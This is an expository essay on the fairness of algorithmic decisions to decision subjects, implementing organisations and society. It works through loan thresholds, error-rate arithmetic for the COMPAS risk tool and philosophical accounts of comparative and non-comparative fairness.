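# Fairness of AI Decisions to Subjects, Implementers and Society

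## AI decisions and the three groups they concern

Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a benefit or release before trial. The model estimates something nobody can know yet, such as whether a person will repay, do the job well or turn up in court, and the organisation acts on the estimate. The practice predates the current wave of AI. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report from a workshop held by the Computing Community Consortium, a US computing research body, traces attempts to predict reoffending to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the twentieth century. One change since then is scale. A system makes the same mistake every time the same kind of applicant comes along, whereas one recruiter might have made it only now and then.

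Algorithmic fairness is the study of when AI decisions are fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the phrase has no special moral meaning, so the question is whether using the algorithm is fair in the ordinary sense. People disagree about that sense, partly because their positions differ. Refusing a loan can seem fair to the lender and unfair to the applicant, while a member of the public who sees ten thousand refusals may have a different worry. Below, a *standard of fairness* is a test that a decision or policy passes or fails, stated from the position of the person it is about, the organisation that makes it, or society.

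### From data to decision

Suppose a woman applies to a lender for a loan. The lender has fitted a model to records of earlier borrowers, including their incomes, their credit histories and whether they repaid. The model uses her details to compute a *score*, an estimate of the probability of some outcome. Her score is 75%, the estimated chance that she will repay. The lender compares the score with a *threshold*, the value at which its decision changes, and grants or refuses the loan. If it grants the loan, it finds out months or years later whether she repays.

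This lender gains 10 when a borrower repays, loses 40 when a borrower defaults, and gets 0 when it refuses. It would lose money on average by lending to anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying, so it sets its threshold at 80% and refuses her. The model contributed only her score, and a lender that stood to lose 20 on a default would grant her the loan on the same score. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that even with perfectly accurate probabilities, the best decision depends on what each kind of success and mistake is worth to the decision-maker.

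People make choices at every link in this chain, including the data. A lender learns who repays only from the people it lends to, so it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem, which some researchers call "selective labels", along with several others. For instance, repayment records may cover only formal banks and so leave out the informal loans an immigrant has repaid within her community. Other gaps are deliberate. Bankruptcies drop off an American credit report after seven or ten years because of a view about how long they should count against a person, not for the sake of accuracy. Limiting the decision to granting or refusing a loan is also a choice, since the lender could have offered the applicant a longer loan at a lower rate.

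The score is also easy to misread. She will either repay or default, and neither outcome alone can show whether 75% was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that risk scores in general can be accurate about a class of people and still be wrong about an individual. The lender's estimate is good if about three in four of the people who receive it repay.

In the simplest case, a computer turns a score into a decision by applying the threshold. Often, though, a person uses the score to make the decision, and a fairness property that holds for the scores may not hold for that person's decisions. CCC cites two examples from criminal justice. When Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing, only some judges appeared to use them. In an online experiment, participants were more likely to go above the algorithm's estimate when the defendant was black.

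The last link is the outcome, and the two parties to a decision care about different ones. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) uses one variable for what the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity or a defendant's re-offending, and another for what the person affected cares about, such as income or time spent in jail. Models typically predict the first. The lender's model was not trained to estimate how much a refusal would harm the applicant, and that harm varies a lot. Mitchell and colleagues contrast a person who needs the money for an education with one who wants a holiday home.

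### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the lender *flags* every applicant it predicts will default, and refuses everyone it flags. Here are 1,000 invented applicants, sorted by whether the lender flagged them and whether they would default if given a loan.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, refused | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged, granted | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
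| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A "positive" is a prediction of the outcome the system is designed to detect. Here that outcome is default, so a positive is bad news for the applicant. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* instead treats repayment as the positive outcome in its error table. A good payer whom the lender refuses is therefore a false negative in that table and a false positive here, but her grievance is the same.

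Three rates come out of the table.

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags anyway. Of the 800 who would repay, the lender flags 100, or 12.5%.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the system misses. Of the 200 who would default, it misses 50, or 25%.
- *Predictive value* is the share of flagged people who do have the predicted outcome. Of the 250 flagged, 150 would default, or 60%.

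The false positive rate and the predictive value are easy to confuse because the same 100 people are the errors in both. They make up an eighth of the good payers and two fifths of the refused. Which denominator someone uses depends largely on who they are. An applicant who knows that she would have repaid compares herself with other good payers, while the lender, which knows only whom it flagged, looks at the people in the top row. Measures built on the two denominators can conflict when a lender tries to equalise both across groups.

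*Calibration* is a property of the scores rather than of the decisions. Scores are calibrated when, in every group, the outcome occurs at the predicted rate among people with the same score. If 400 applicants are each given a 75% chance of repaying, about 300 of them should repay, and the rate should be about 75% among both the men and the women.

The rates in the table don't show which people bear the mistakes. CCC notes that two algorithms with identical error rates can go wrong on very different sets of individuals, with profound consequences for their welfare. The lender also could not fill in the top row from its own records. It refused those 250 people, so it doesn't know how many would have repaid. An auditor has to estimate that number or find it by experiment. One proposal is to approve some low-scoring applicants at random and see whether they repay.

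### Who belongs to which group

*Decision subjects* are the people an AI-based decision is about, such as loan applicants or defendants. The *implementer* is the organisation that adopts the AI system and acts on its output. *Society* is everyone affected by the overall pattern of decisions, including people who are not decision subjects.

The division into subjects, implementers and society does not seem to come from any single author, and much of the literature uses only part of it. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) considers a decision-maker with goals and the decision subjects whose lives the decisions affect. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) sets the decision-maker's short-term business goals against the subjects' wish for fair treatment. In economics, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and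 colleagues, 2020) instead distinguishes a policymaker's view of social welfare from the private objective of whoever designs the algorithm, which is close to the split between society and the implementer. The model by Gupta and colleagues includes all three positions, with society's represented by a *social planner*, an imagined decision-maker who ranks policies by how benefits and harms fall across society.

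The boundaries between the three groups are not always clear. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) identifies six roles around a machine-learning system: creators, operators, executors (who make the decisions), decision-subjects, data-subjects (whose records trained the model) and examiners. One person can hold several roles. Somebody who plans a drive on a phone is operator, executor and decision-subject at once, and has nobody to complain to about unfairness except perhaps the app company. With a loan, the roles are held by different people, some of whom are hard to place in any of the three groups.

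A vendor builds the system but makes no decisions about applicants. *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (Nakao and Yokota, 2023) counts outsourced IT firms as part of the organisation "for convenience". That is harmless for many purposes, but it would confuse the best-known dispute in the field, which concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be re-arrested. Its vendor, Northpointe, publicly defended it as fair, but the implementers were courts. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) reports that legal professionals whom the researcher Angèle Christin interviewed about risk-assessment tools were often unimpressed by them and criticised the companies that made them. A vendor and its customers can disagree about whether the product is any good, so the vendor needs to be named separately when they do.

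Caseworkers and other front-line staff are mostly part of the implementer. Tomsett and colleagues class a lender's counter staff as operators and the senior employees who set the business rule as executors, because the person at the counter only passes the decision on. But front-line staff sometimes do more than that. Christin found probation officers who changed the variables they entered until the tool produced the score they thought the defendant deserved. An officer who does that is making the decision, whatever their formal role. Colleagues may also have different ideas of fairness. In workshops that Nakao and Yokota describe, a bank's data scientists wanted information about sensitive attributes, while its loan officers wanted a way to report attributes that should play no part in a decision. Nakao and Yokota conclude that the data scientists equated fairness with the absence of discriminatory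 bias and the loan officers with a match to their own intuition. Requests for interface features are limited evidence for that conclusion, but the two professions were clearly looking for different things.

Relatives and neighbours are harder still, because the decision affects them without being about them. If a lender refuses one member of a family, another member may become less able to repay their own loan. Mitchell and colleagues use this case to show that the usual evaluations wrongly treat each decision as separate. Nakao and Yokota speak of "indirect recipients", who include a borrower's business partners and the community a defendant comes from. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to the burdens that risk prediction puts on communities with many members in prison. All of these people count as society. So do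 the past borrowers whose records trained the model, whom *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) distinguishes from the current applicant. A member of society can also become a decision subject, for example if the refused borrower's brother applies to the same lender next month. A regulator acts on society's behalf, but it has its own duties and budget, and its view of a case may differ from the public's.

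### Three questions inside "fair to whom?"

The question "fair to whom?" may be about whose interests count, whose perspective is used to judge fairness, or who has the authority to decide. Each of these can have a different answer.

Mulligan and colleagues drew up a checklist to help people from different disciplines identify what they disagree about when they discuss fairness. One entry, "stakeholder viewpoint", contains the question "Fair as seen from whose point of view?" and a note that this person might not be the subject of the analysis. A separate entry covers the subject, meaning for whom or what fairness is at stake. COMPAS shows why the two need separate entries. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2016 that among defendants who were not re-arrested, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Those defendants' interests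 were at stake, but the viewpoint was ProPublica's, and Mulligan and colleagues read many of its concerns as those of a citizen at large. Legislatures and courts, rather than the defendants or ProPublica, decided whether to use the tool.

The same separation reveals an oddity in the model by Gupta and colleagues. Their social planner judges from society's position, but the planner's formula counts only the benefits and harms to decision subjects, compared group by group. The brother and the business partner have no weight in it unless they also apply for a loan. Kasy and Abebe, by contrast, object that fairness measures consider only the people an algorithm makes decisions about, and they assess its effect on inequality in the whole population. Both approaches could be said to represent society, but they count different people.

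Technical work most easily skips the question of who has the authority to choose a definition of fairness. The checklist has entries for the "provider", who is supposed to behave fairly, and for the "implementer", by which Mulligan and colleagues mean the engineers, lawyers and others who put fairness into practice (a different sense from the one above), but neither entry covers this question. CCC treats it as a fairness concern in its own right, alongside discrimination against groups and the failure to treat people as individuals. Kasy and Abebe ask "who gets to pick the objective function" and tie the answer to ownership and control of data and algorithms. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong argues that choosing a fairness measure means choosing between competing values, so the choice is first a political question and calls for a political resolution. In the lending case, the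 lender chooses by default because it owns the model, but this control gives no reason to think its standard is the right one. The applicant's interest in the loan does not entitle her to set the threshold either.

### The refusal

The lender has turned down the woman with the 75% score. She might ask why, when three out of four people with her score would have repaid the loan. The lender might ask whether its estimates are good enough, and its losses on default large enough, to justify refusing everyone with that score. The public might ask which families and neighbourhoods end up without credit when this lender and every other lender with a similar model use the same cutoff.

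## One set of predictions measured from three positions

The applicant, the lender and the public could each take a different number from the same table of predictions and outcomes. Arvind Narayanan made this point in a 2018 conference tutorial, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, using the example of a tool that labels defendants high-risk. The decision-maker asks what share of the people with that label will reoffend, which is the label's predictive value. The defendant asks how likely a wrongful label is, which Narayanan measures by the false positive rate. Society asks whether the people selected are demographically balanced, which depends on the share of each demographic group that the tool flags. The technical literature calls equal shares *demographic parity*.

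Narayanan asked the three questions in the talk, but they do not appear in the published abstract. The abstract does contain the underlying argument that the search for one true definition of fairness is "not a fruitful direction", because technical considerations cannot settle moral debates. The idea of judging one tool from several positions predates the talk. When ProPublica answered Northpointe's defence of COMPAS in 2016, it quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that the tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. But later writers mostly credit Narayanan. *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic ‘fairness’ into practice*, a 2019 tutorial by Holstein, Wallach and colleagues for people who build products, cites him for the point that stakeholders can see fairness differently. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* draws on him when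 it sorts statistical definitions by viewpoint. Narayanan has since turned away from statistical definitions of fairness.

### The COMPAS counts

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. They counted a person as reoffending, as this section does, if police arrested that person for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. This measure can count people who committed no new crime, and it misses the many crimes that lead to no arrest.

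ProPublica followed 7,214 people in this part of its analysis, 6,150 of whom were black or white. The percentages in the lower half of the table are calculated from the counts in the upper half.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
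| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |

A judge deciding how much weight to give a COMPAS flag would look at the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, which was about six in ten for both black and white defendants. A defendant who was never going to reoffend would look at the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged, which was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones. Someone concerned with balance between the groups would look at the share of all defendants flagged, which was well over half for black defendants and about a third for white ones. Northpointe based its defence on the predictive values and, ProPublica reported, dismissed the other errors as of "no practical use to a practitioner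 in a criminal justice agency". The gap in false flags also appears at a higher threshold. When ProPublica's reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be falsely flagged.

In its reply to the company, ProPublica confused two of these denominators. It wrote that 45% of black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, against 23% of comparable white ones. Those figures are the percentages of black and white defendants flagged as higher risk among those who did not reoffend. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, 37% of the black defendants and 41% of the white ones did not reoffend, so the tool was wrong slightly more often about the white defendants it flagged.

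*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that these counts include too many reoffenders because of an error in building the dataset. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. This changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only from non-reoffenders, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Mulligan and colleagues also point out that ProPublica looked mostly at the scores in isolation, not at what judges did with them.

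### Why the numbers pull apart

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that the gap in error rates results directly from using a tool without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. In the arithmetic that follows, *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

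In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend. The tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. Among flagged people, true and false positives stand in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so multiplying the true positives by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

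For the white defendants, 966 reoffended and 1,488 did not, so the first factor is 966/1,488, or 0.649. The second is 349/505, or 0.691, and the third is 505/966, or 0.523. Their product is 0.235, which matches the 23.5% in the table. The 966s and the 505s cancel and leave 349/1,488, which is the false positive rate by definition. The identity therefore holds for any such table, whatever tool made the predictions and whatever outcome it predicted.

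If the white defendants' predictive value and false negative rate stay fixed and only *p* changes, from 39.4% to the black defendants' 51.4%, the first factor rises from 0.649 to 1.059 and the false positive rate rises from 23.5% to about 38%. The rate rises even though the tool's treatment of people hasn't changed, because the group contains more reoffenders to catch and fewer non-reoffenders to divide the mistakes among. The actual rate for black defendants was higher, at 45%, mainly because COMPAS also caught a larger share of reoffenders among them than among white defendants.

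Two of the three rates can match if the third gives way. Suppose the county wanted black defendants to have the white false positive rate while a flag kept its 63% predictive value. The identity then requires a false negative rate of about 62%, so the tool would miss well over half of the black defendants who went on to reoffend, up from 28%. Equal error rates push the problem onto predictive value instead. Notes for *CS 294*, a course on fairness in machine learning, give the same relation solved for PPV:

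PPV = *p*(1 − FNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR]

If white defendants had the same error rates as black defendants, only about 51% of flagged white defendants would reoffend, compared with 63% of flagged black defendants. A judge would have to remember that the same flag meant a different likelihood of reoffending for each group.

Allen Downey (2018) reanalysed ProPublica's data and modelled predictive values that were exactly equal for black and white defendants, both among those flagged and among those not flagged. At the two groups' actual reoffending rates, his model gives false positive rates of roughly 53% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. COMPAS's actual gap is narrower because its predictive values are only roughly equal. Fully achieving the equality Northpointe defended would therefore have widened the gap ProPublica criticised.

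Differences in reoffending rates also bring society's measure into the conflict. The share of a group that a tool flags is *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR. If two groups have the same error rates, their flagged shares differ by the gap in *p* multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). The difference disappears only if the groups reoffend equally often or the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which would make it useless. For COMPAS, however, the difference would be small. Giving both groups the tool's error rates for all defendants together would mean flagging about 48% of black defendants and 44% of white ones. Under Downey's equal predictive values, the shares would be about 67% and 27%. On these data, the defendant's and society's measures can therefore nearly be satisfied together, but satisfying the decision-maker's measure means departing from both.

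Other results extend the conflict from flags to the scores themselves. In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan examined three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. They proved that a tool can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* calls these two exceptions "trivial, degenerate, or even utopian", and neither held in Broward County. A better algorithm would reduce the conflict but not remove it. Replacing the algorithm with a judge would not remove it either, because a judge's guesses about who will reoffend produce a table with the same four cells. A set of online notes on Narayanan's tutorial, also titled *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, records that the impossibility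 theorems apply to human decisions too.

### Does each measure belong to one group?

The arithmetic is correct, but it is much less clear which measure belongs to which person. For example, a defendant's chance of being wrongly flagged depends on what she knows. If she is certain that she will not reoffend, her chance is the false positive rate, which is 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If she has no idea whether she will reoffend and has not yet seen her COMPAS score, it is the number of false positives divided by everyone in her group, which is 22% and 14%. If she has been flagged and wonders whether the flag is a mistake, the chance is 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants. These last figures are 100% minus the predictive value, so they come from the decision-maker's measure, and they reverse the racial gap.

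Defendants who will reoffend are decision subjects too. COMPAS gave low scores to 48% of white defendants who reoffended and 28% of black defendants who did, so the white defendants benefited from its mistakes more often. A defendant who wants to be released whether or not they will reoffend may not care about error rates. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* observes that when everyone affected prefers the same decision, it makes sense to compare how often each group gets it. Here that means comparing the share of each group that is flagged, the measure Narayanan assigned to society. The subject's measure changes again in hiring, where applicants want to be selected. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that a qualified applicant cares most about the chance that a qualified person gets the job, while the firm cares most about the chance that a person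 it hires is qualified.

Organisations care about error rates, at least when they set a system up. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019) reports that justice officials had provisionally chosen to weigh its algorithm's two kinds of error equally. An agency that makes such a choice is thinking about both kinds of mistake before it sees any individual. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) uses an example that weighs failing to foresee an arrest for violent crime at five to one. It adds that stakeholders usually agree on such ratios quickly, although different groups might well choose different ones and so get different risk results. The argument for treating predictive value as the decision-maker's measure is that a court, like the lender, knows only whom the tool has flagged. Northpointe's remark about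 practitioners is therefore more plausible for a judge deciding a single case than for an organisation setting up a system.

Society's interests are the hardest to represent with one metric. *Value Cards* (2020), a toolkit for teaching students about the social effects of machine learning, includes role cards for a debate over a model that predicts reoffending. The defendant wants a lower false positive rate, as in Narayanan's scheme. But community members, who worry about safety, may want fewer false negatives, and fairness advocates may want a smaller disparity between black and white defendants. Both of these roles represent the public, and their goals can conflict. A lower threshold would catch more of the 993 reoffenders whom COMPAS missed in these two groups, but it would also wrongly flag more people.

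Balance also depends on the group used for comparison. Black defendants made up 72% of the black and white defendants whom COMPAS flagged, compared with 60% of those it scored. Comparing the flagged defendants with everyone in the county would reflect the effects of arrests as well as those of the tool.

So a person's position is only a rough guide to the measure they need. What they know and which choice they face matter at least as much, and both change between setting up a tool, receiving a score and seeing the outcome. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the disagreement without referring to positions. It links equal predictive value to the idea that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and equal error rates to the idea that groups should experience comparable errors. A judge or a defendant could hold either idea. Wanting a low error rate is also different from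 wanting an equal one. If the county raised the false positive rate for white defendants to 45%, the gap would vanish, but no black defendant would be better off.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The usual view of the COMPAS dispute, still found in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that each side was right about a different measure of fairness. This view assumes that both measures track something about fairness, which some philosophers deny.

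Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, illustrates his objection with a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only each person's stride length. A stride of 160 means an 80% chance of being too tall, for men and women alike, and the organisers exclude everyone at or above that length. Men are taller on average, and in Long's example the rule wrongly excludes 40 of the 80 men who are short enough (50%) and 20 of the 100 such women (20%). Yet the rule does not overestimate men's height, and the organisers apply the same cutoff to everyone. To equalise the false positive rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

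Long's account starts from the risk of wrong decisions in any procedure that acts on predictions. A fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of the people exposed to that risk through its choice of threshold. Once the threshold is right, Long argues, fairness requires calibration, and equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. To challenge the view that equal rates are a matter of racial justice, he imagines the county using COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants to get the money. Long concludes that critics should look beyond false positive rates for unfairness in COMPAS, but not that COMPAS is fair.

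Long's argument goes too far in saying that when groups differ in their base rates, equal false positive rates necessarily require different thresholds. For example, one group of 100 people might have 50 with a 90% risk of reoffending and 50 with a 10% risk, while another has 40 with a 70% risk and 60 with a 20% risk. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 50% for everybody, about 50 people in the first group and 40 in the second will reoffend, yet the false positive rate is 10% in the first and 20% in the second. The group with more reoffenders has the *lower* rate because its scores better separate those who will reoffend from those who won't. False positive rates depend on the information available about each group as well as its base rate, so a county could narrow a gap by collecting better information instead of moving a threshold.

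Brian Hedden extended the sceptical case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In his example, everyone holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reports that chance as the score and predicts heads whenever it is above one half. It is hard to see how anyone could predict more fairly. Hedden then sorts the people into two rooms and supposes that the coins land heads at the marked rates.

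| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 75%, 8 marked 12.5% | 10 marked 60%, 10 marked 40% |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share flagged as heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |

All three of Narayanan's measures differ between the rooms, although the same number of coins land heads in each and the predictor does not use room membership. Of the familiar statistical criteria, only calibration could still be a requirement of fairness after this example. The example undermines a defence of COMPAS based on equal predictive value as much as it undermines ProPublica's accusation based on unequal error rates, because neither statistic can show by itself that a predictor is fair or unfair.

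Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the analogy fails for most real systems. The mark on a coin is a fact about that coin, but COMPAS has no such fact about a defendant and infers a score from the records of similar people. They argue that this difference matters morally, and that equality between groups may be a condition of fairness for predictions inferred from other people's records, even if it is not for the coins. Their reply does show that a conclusion about the coins can't be applied to defendants without further argument. It doesn't settle which measures of equality courts should satisfy, and the measures conflict, so courts can't satisfy them all.

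The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a more modest role for error rates. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) she argues that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants, and about 0.76 among white ones. If a wrongful flag is as bad for one person as for another, that difference is a reason to suspect that someone has balanced the two errors differently for each group. In Long's framework, however, the balance lies in the threshold, and one threshold can yield different ratios in groups with different risks. In the coin rooms the ratios are three to one and one to one, though nobody has balanced the errors at all. Hellman treats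 an unequal ratio as evidence of unfairness rather than unfairness itself, so it can mislead in a particular case and still be useful.

That seems the best-supported position. Narayanan reports that he and his co-authors took a similar line in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, where they called equal error rates a meaningful metric but treated every fairness metric as a diagnostic, not a constraint to satisfy. Error rates can reveal a problem that calibration misses. Suppose a county gave every black defendant a score of 51%, the group's average, and assessed white defendants one by one. The scores would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 50%, the county would flag every black defendant, including all 1,795 who did not reoffend. Long can still condemn this, since he does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness, but the false positive rate of 100% is what would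 lead an auditor to investigate.

Calibration can also be a reason to criticize COMPAS. Downey found the scores about equally calibrated for black and white defendants but not for men and women. Women reoffended substantially less often than men with the same score, and a woman typically scored one or two points higher than a man with the same actual risk. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of the women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who treated a given score alike for both sexes was therefore holding women to a harsher threshold. On Long's account, this is a real unfairness, separate from the racial gap that made the tool notorious. Northpointe offered a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

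## Fairness to the person who is decided about

If a woman and a man in Broward County are equally likely to reoffend, but COMPAS scores her at 7 and him at 6, she can object that he got a better score for the same risk and that her own score is too high. These objections are separate, because if the tool had overrated every man as much as it overrated her, the first would no longer apply, but her score would still be too high.

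Her objection about the man is a *comparative complaint*, meaning that someone treated her worse than another person without good reason. Her objection about her own score is a *non-comparative complaint*, meaning that someone denied her something they owe everyone, regardless of how they treated others. A full standard of fairness for decision subjects has to cover both kinds of complaint, and it has three conditions.

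- *Equal treatment*: the organisation treats her no worse than relevantly similar people, unless it has a good reason.
- *Sound grounds*: the decision rests on accurate information that bears on the question.
- *Respect*: the way the organisation decides takes her seriously as a person whose interests count.

A decision can meet all three and still turn out to be a mistake. The loan applicant with the 75% score might have repaid, but the lender could not have known that. The refusal would be unfair to her, however, if the 75% came from somebody else's credit file.

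### Whether a complaint needs another person

Hellman argued in *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016) that both kinds of complaint appear in American equal protection law. On the comparative view, a law discriminates when it fails to treat people as equals, and on the non-comparative view, when it denies someone the treatment she has a right to. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons replied in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* (2016) that discrimination means drawing unjustified distinctions between people, so every complaint about it must involve a comparison.

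Hellman answers in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* that people usually word these complaints as comparisons, but the wording doesn't settle what makes the treatment wrong. A white applicant rejected by a university may point to applicants of other races who got in. But if universities have a duty to ignore race, using her race wrongs her regardless of who else got in, and the other applicants only drew her attention to it. This is true even if the duty exists for the sake of equality. A legislature might fix a five-year sentence for some offence in order to reduce racial disparities. A judge who then imposes seven years wrongs the offender, and we can see this without looking at other sentences.

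One way to apply Hellman's distinction is to ask whether the person would still have a complaint if the organisation had treated everyone equally badly. Sometimes they would not, as when a branch manager waives the lender's 80% threshold for a golf partner who scored 75% but applies it to the woman with the same score. She got what the rule prescribes, and she would have no complaint if the manager had applied it to both.

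That example also helps answer a criticism of the equal treatment condition. In *Fairness as Equal Concession*, van Nood and Yeomans (2021) argue that common technical definitions of fairness are versions of "treat like cases alike", and that this slogan supplies no independent standard. In their view, someone must first decide which similarities matter, and once an organisation has the right criteria and can apply them confidently, the slogan adds nothing. They are right that it can't determine the criteria. Two applicants with the same income look alike until the lender asks about their debts. But equal treatment still matters once the criteria are settled, because even if the lender had perfect criteria and applied them perfectly to the woman, she would still have a complaint about the golf partner.

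### Claims, shares and chances

The philosopher John Broome developed an influential account of comparative fairness for cases where there isn't enough of a good for everyone. He defines a *claim* as a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person in particular, for example because of need, desert or a promise. In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) retells Broome's example of a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One candidate has special talents that make success more likely. Sending her may be best overall, but it seems unfair to her, because her talent doesn't weaken her claim to stay behind.

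Fairness, for Broome, means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If *n* people have claims of strengths *c*₁ to *c*ₙ on something divisible, person *i* should get this share of it:

share of *i* = *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

When a good is indivisible, people should get chances of receiving it in proportion to the strength of their claims. If one patient's claim to a single dose of medicine is twice as strong as another's, a fair lottery gives the first patient a two-thirds chance and the second a one-third chance.

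A threshold gives the good to everyone above it and no chance to anyone below it. Vredenburgh concludes that this is unfair unless everyone above the threshold has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none. A weighted lottery would be fairer, though she treats fairness as one reason among several, and efficiency or overall welfare can outweigh it.

Many philosophers think the person with the strongest claim should win, with lotteries only for ties. Brad Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Giving the second person even one chance in a thousand seems wrong. Vredenburgh replies that this intuition is strongest for a single decision and weakens when a person with a moderate claim loses every time, as a patient with moderate kidney disease would if every hospital put severe cases first. The ranking is also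 partly arbitrary, because another acceptable way of classifying the disease might have placed that patient higher.

Vredenburgh's argument works better for kidneys than for loans. A repayment score measures what the lender can expect to earn, and that is a poor guide to what anyone owes the applicant. The person who most needs the money may well have the lowest score. Vredenburgh accepts that creditworthy people have a claim on banks as a group but not on any particular bank, and she holds that an institution's public rules help to create claims. So if a lender has publicly promised loans to everyone who scores above 80%, the promise gives those applicants equal claims and gives none to the woman with 75%. By Vredenburgh's test, the threshold could then be fair to her. It would be harder to defend if this were the only lender in reach and she badly needed the loan.

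Broome's account of fairness excludes non-comparative complaints. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly* (2017), quotes him as saying that when all the candidates get the same amount, fairness is perfect even if the amount is nothing. Broome also thinks that claims ought to be satisfied, but for reasons other than fairness. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to limiting fairness to relative satisfaction. Ordinary usage supports Saunders. If a teacher fails a whole class without reading the essays, the students will call it unfair, although they all got the same grade. Anyone who prefers Broome's narrower usage can treat sound grounds and respect as matters of justice instead, without changing the organisation's duties to its applicants.

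### Two hiring tools

Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply for call-centre jobs, and 200 of the women and 240 of the men would do the job well. A tool advertised as a personality assessment in fact picks one applicant in five at random. On average, it rejects 80% of the capable applicants in each group (160 women and 192 men) and passes 20% of the unsuitable ones. Women and men therefore have the same error rates and the same selection rate, although the scores contain no information about any applicant.

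Narayanan suspects that some real products come close to scoring candidates at random and has called them "elaborate random number generators". Some score candidates on a recorded video interview, others on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested a video tool called Retorio, it gave much higher scores to the same recording after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. A tool that scored at random would pass a bias audit that compared only error rates or selection rates. To detect the problem, an employer would have to compare scores with later performance, which it sees only for the people it hires.

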